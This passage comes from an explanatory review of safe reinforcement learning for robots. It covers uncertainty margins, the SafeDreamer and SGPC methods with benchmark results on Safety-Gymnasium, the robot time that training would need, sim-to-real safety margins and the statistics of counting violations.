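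The margin may also be too small where data are scarce. The formula, as Narava and colleagues write it, includes the average noise the networks predict but not the disagreement between them. Suppose one network predicts a position of 1 and another predicts 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a margin of two standard deviations, the pessimistic prediction is 1.8, although one network predicts 1. Dyna-SAuR would avoid states where the networks disagree like this.

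### Getting more from each step

PPO-Lag and CPO use each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discard it. Off-policy methods such as SAC store their experience and train on it many times. Model-based methods also use the data to generate imagined experience.

Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced the influential SafeDreamer method in 2023. It learns a world model, a network that compresses observations, including camera images, and predicts how the compressed version will change, along with the reward and cost. The agent can plan and practise inside this model, using a Lagrange multiplier to weight the predicted cost. Dyna-SAuR also practises in a learned model, but adds a shield for steps in the real environment.

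*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) improves off-policy learning without a world model. It is designed to reduce the oscillation of Lagrangian methods around the cost limit.

For each remembered state, SGPC takes the action that the current policy would choose and estimates its future cost. If the estimate is above the limit, SGPC tries small random changes to the action, 15 for walking robots and 63 for navigation tasks. It picks the changed action that best balances a lower predicted cost against a small change, and the update pulls the policy towards that action.

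For example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and an action of 0.5 has a predicted cost of 30. Changing the action to 0.4 would lower the predicted cost to 27. If the method adds a penalty of 10 per unit of change, the original action is penalized 5 for its excess cost, while the new one is penalized 2 for its excess cost and 1 for the change, or 3 in total. SGPC therefore uses 0.4 as the target, even though its predicted cost is still over the limit.

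A separate multiplier sets the strength of the pull. It grows whenever SGPC finds a better action and never falls, so when the policy drifts back over the limit, the pull is immediately as strong as before. All of this happens during updates, and the agent carries out its own actions unchanged in the environment, so SGPC is not a shield.

Step counts are comparable only when the task, the cost limit and the simulator match. Liu and colleagues did not test SafeDreamer, so we can't tell from their results whether their method or SafeDreamer needs fewer steps. They trained other methods for the same number of steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows the average reward on five of these tasks, with the average cost in brackets. TD3 is another off-policy algorithm.

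| Task | Steps | SAC with SGPC | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 million | 1,121 (4.0) | 932 (17.1) | 1,096 (72.9) | 1,105 (61.1) |
| Walker | 1 million | 2,831 (1.5) | 921 (27.1) | 2,680 (14.1) | 1,520 (44.9) |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 6,006 (0.0) | 5,974 (0.5) | 6,085 (28.6) | 5,393 (1.7) |
| Point Goal | 3 million | 25.6 (12.6) | 20.6 (21.3) | 23.5 (24.1) | 7.1 (19.4) |
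| Car Goal | 3 million | 31.8 (13.0) | 34.8 (25.9) | 29.9 (27.3) | 12.1 (29.6) |

On the two goal tasks, most of the advantage over CPO seems to come from reusing data, since SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag also earned more than twice CPO's reward there without SGPC. SGPC's main benefit is lower cost. SAC with SGPC stayed within the cost limit on all eight tasks, while SAC-Lag exceeded it on four, though by less than 2 units on two of them.

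Liu and colleagues note that CPO's results were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so its low scores show that it learns slowly but not that it would end up worse. Reusing data also takes more network updates per step, so a method that needs fewer steps doesn't necessarily need less computing.

With a cost limit of 5, SAC with SGPC again stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested, but its reward on Point Goal fell to 18.7. TD3-Lag also stayed within the limit on Point Goal and earned a reward of 22.7. SGPC's standard deviation of 9.7 is about what would result if four seeds had learned the task and the fifth had failed.

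These costs are averages over test episodes. On Point Goal, the cost averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so a fair number of episodes probably exceeded 25. The averages also exclude harm during training, when nothing stops the agent from taking dangerous actions.

### How many steps a physical robot could supply

Yun et al., Eisele et al. and Liu et al. all ran their experiments in simulation. The table shows how long a physical robot would need to complete the same number of steps if it acted at the same rate without stopping.

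| Data | Steps | Time between actions | Time on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGPC, Walker | 1 million | 0.008 s | 2.2 hours |
| SGPC, humanoid | 3 million | 0.015 s | 12.5 hours |
| Dyna-SAuR, initial data for Walker | 4 million | 0.008 s | 8.9 hours |

These times are short compared with the 87 days that CRAX's 500 million humanoid steps would take, but falls would lengthen them considerably. If the robot fell once every 500 steps while collecting Walker's initial data, it would fall 8,000 times. At one minute per reset, the resets alone would take more than five days.

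Many robotics researchers therefore train in simulation and transfer only the finished policy. Kim, Oh and colleagues did this for several legged robots in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023). They mainly wanted to save engineering work. Designers of walking robots usually combine many reward terms and tune the weight of each. Kim and colleagues instead expressed much of the desired behaviour as constraints, so they had to tune only one reward coefficient. Their policies worked on physical robots.

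This approach needs no training samples from the physical robot, but the constraints hold only for the simulated one. Engineers have to measure on the physical robot whether a limit on torque or joint speed still holds.

A safety proof for a simulated system also needs an extra margin to hold on hardware. Suppose a quadrotor rises at 4.5 metres per second and its backup policy cuts the motors. Gravity stops it after another 1.03 metres, so in the model it is safe 1.1 metres below the ceiling. If the real motors take 0.05 seconds longer to respond, the quadrotor first rises another 0.23 metres at full speed and overshoots the ceiling by about 16 centimetres. An engineer could prevent this by setting the ceiling 25 centimetres lower in the software, but would have to measure the delay first.

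### Counting violations on the machine

Two of the studies described earlier did train on hardware and measured safety there. Vignola and colleagues measured their race car's average safety cost, while Thananjeyan and colleagues counted individual violations when they tested Recovery RL on a surgical robot. Both studies had only three runs per method.

Such small numbers can't establish that the risk is low. If a machine completes 100 independent trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such trials, the upper bound falls to 0.3%. Yun and colleagues ran that many tests of each trained policy in simulation. On a physical vehicle, 1,000 of the unicycle's 20-second episodes would take about five and a half hours of driving, plus the time to return the vehicle to its start after each one. Any later change to the policy or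 the vehicle could require new tests.
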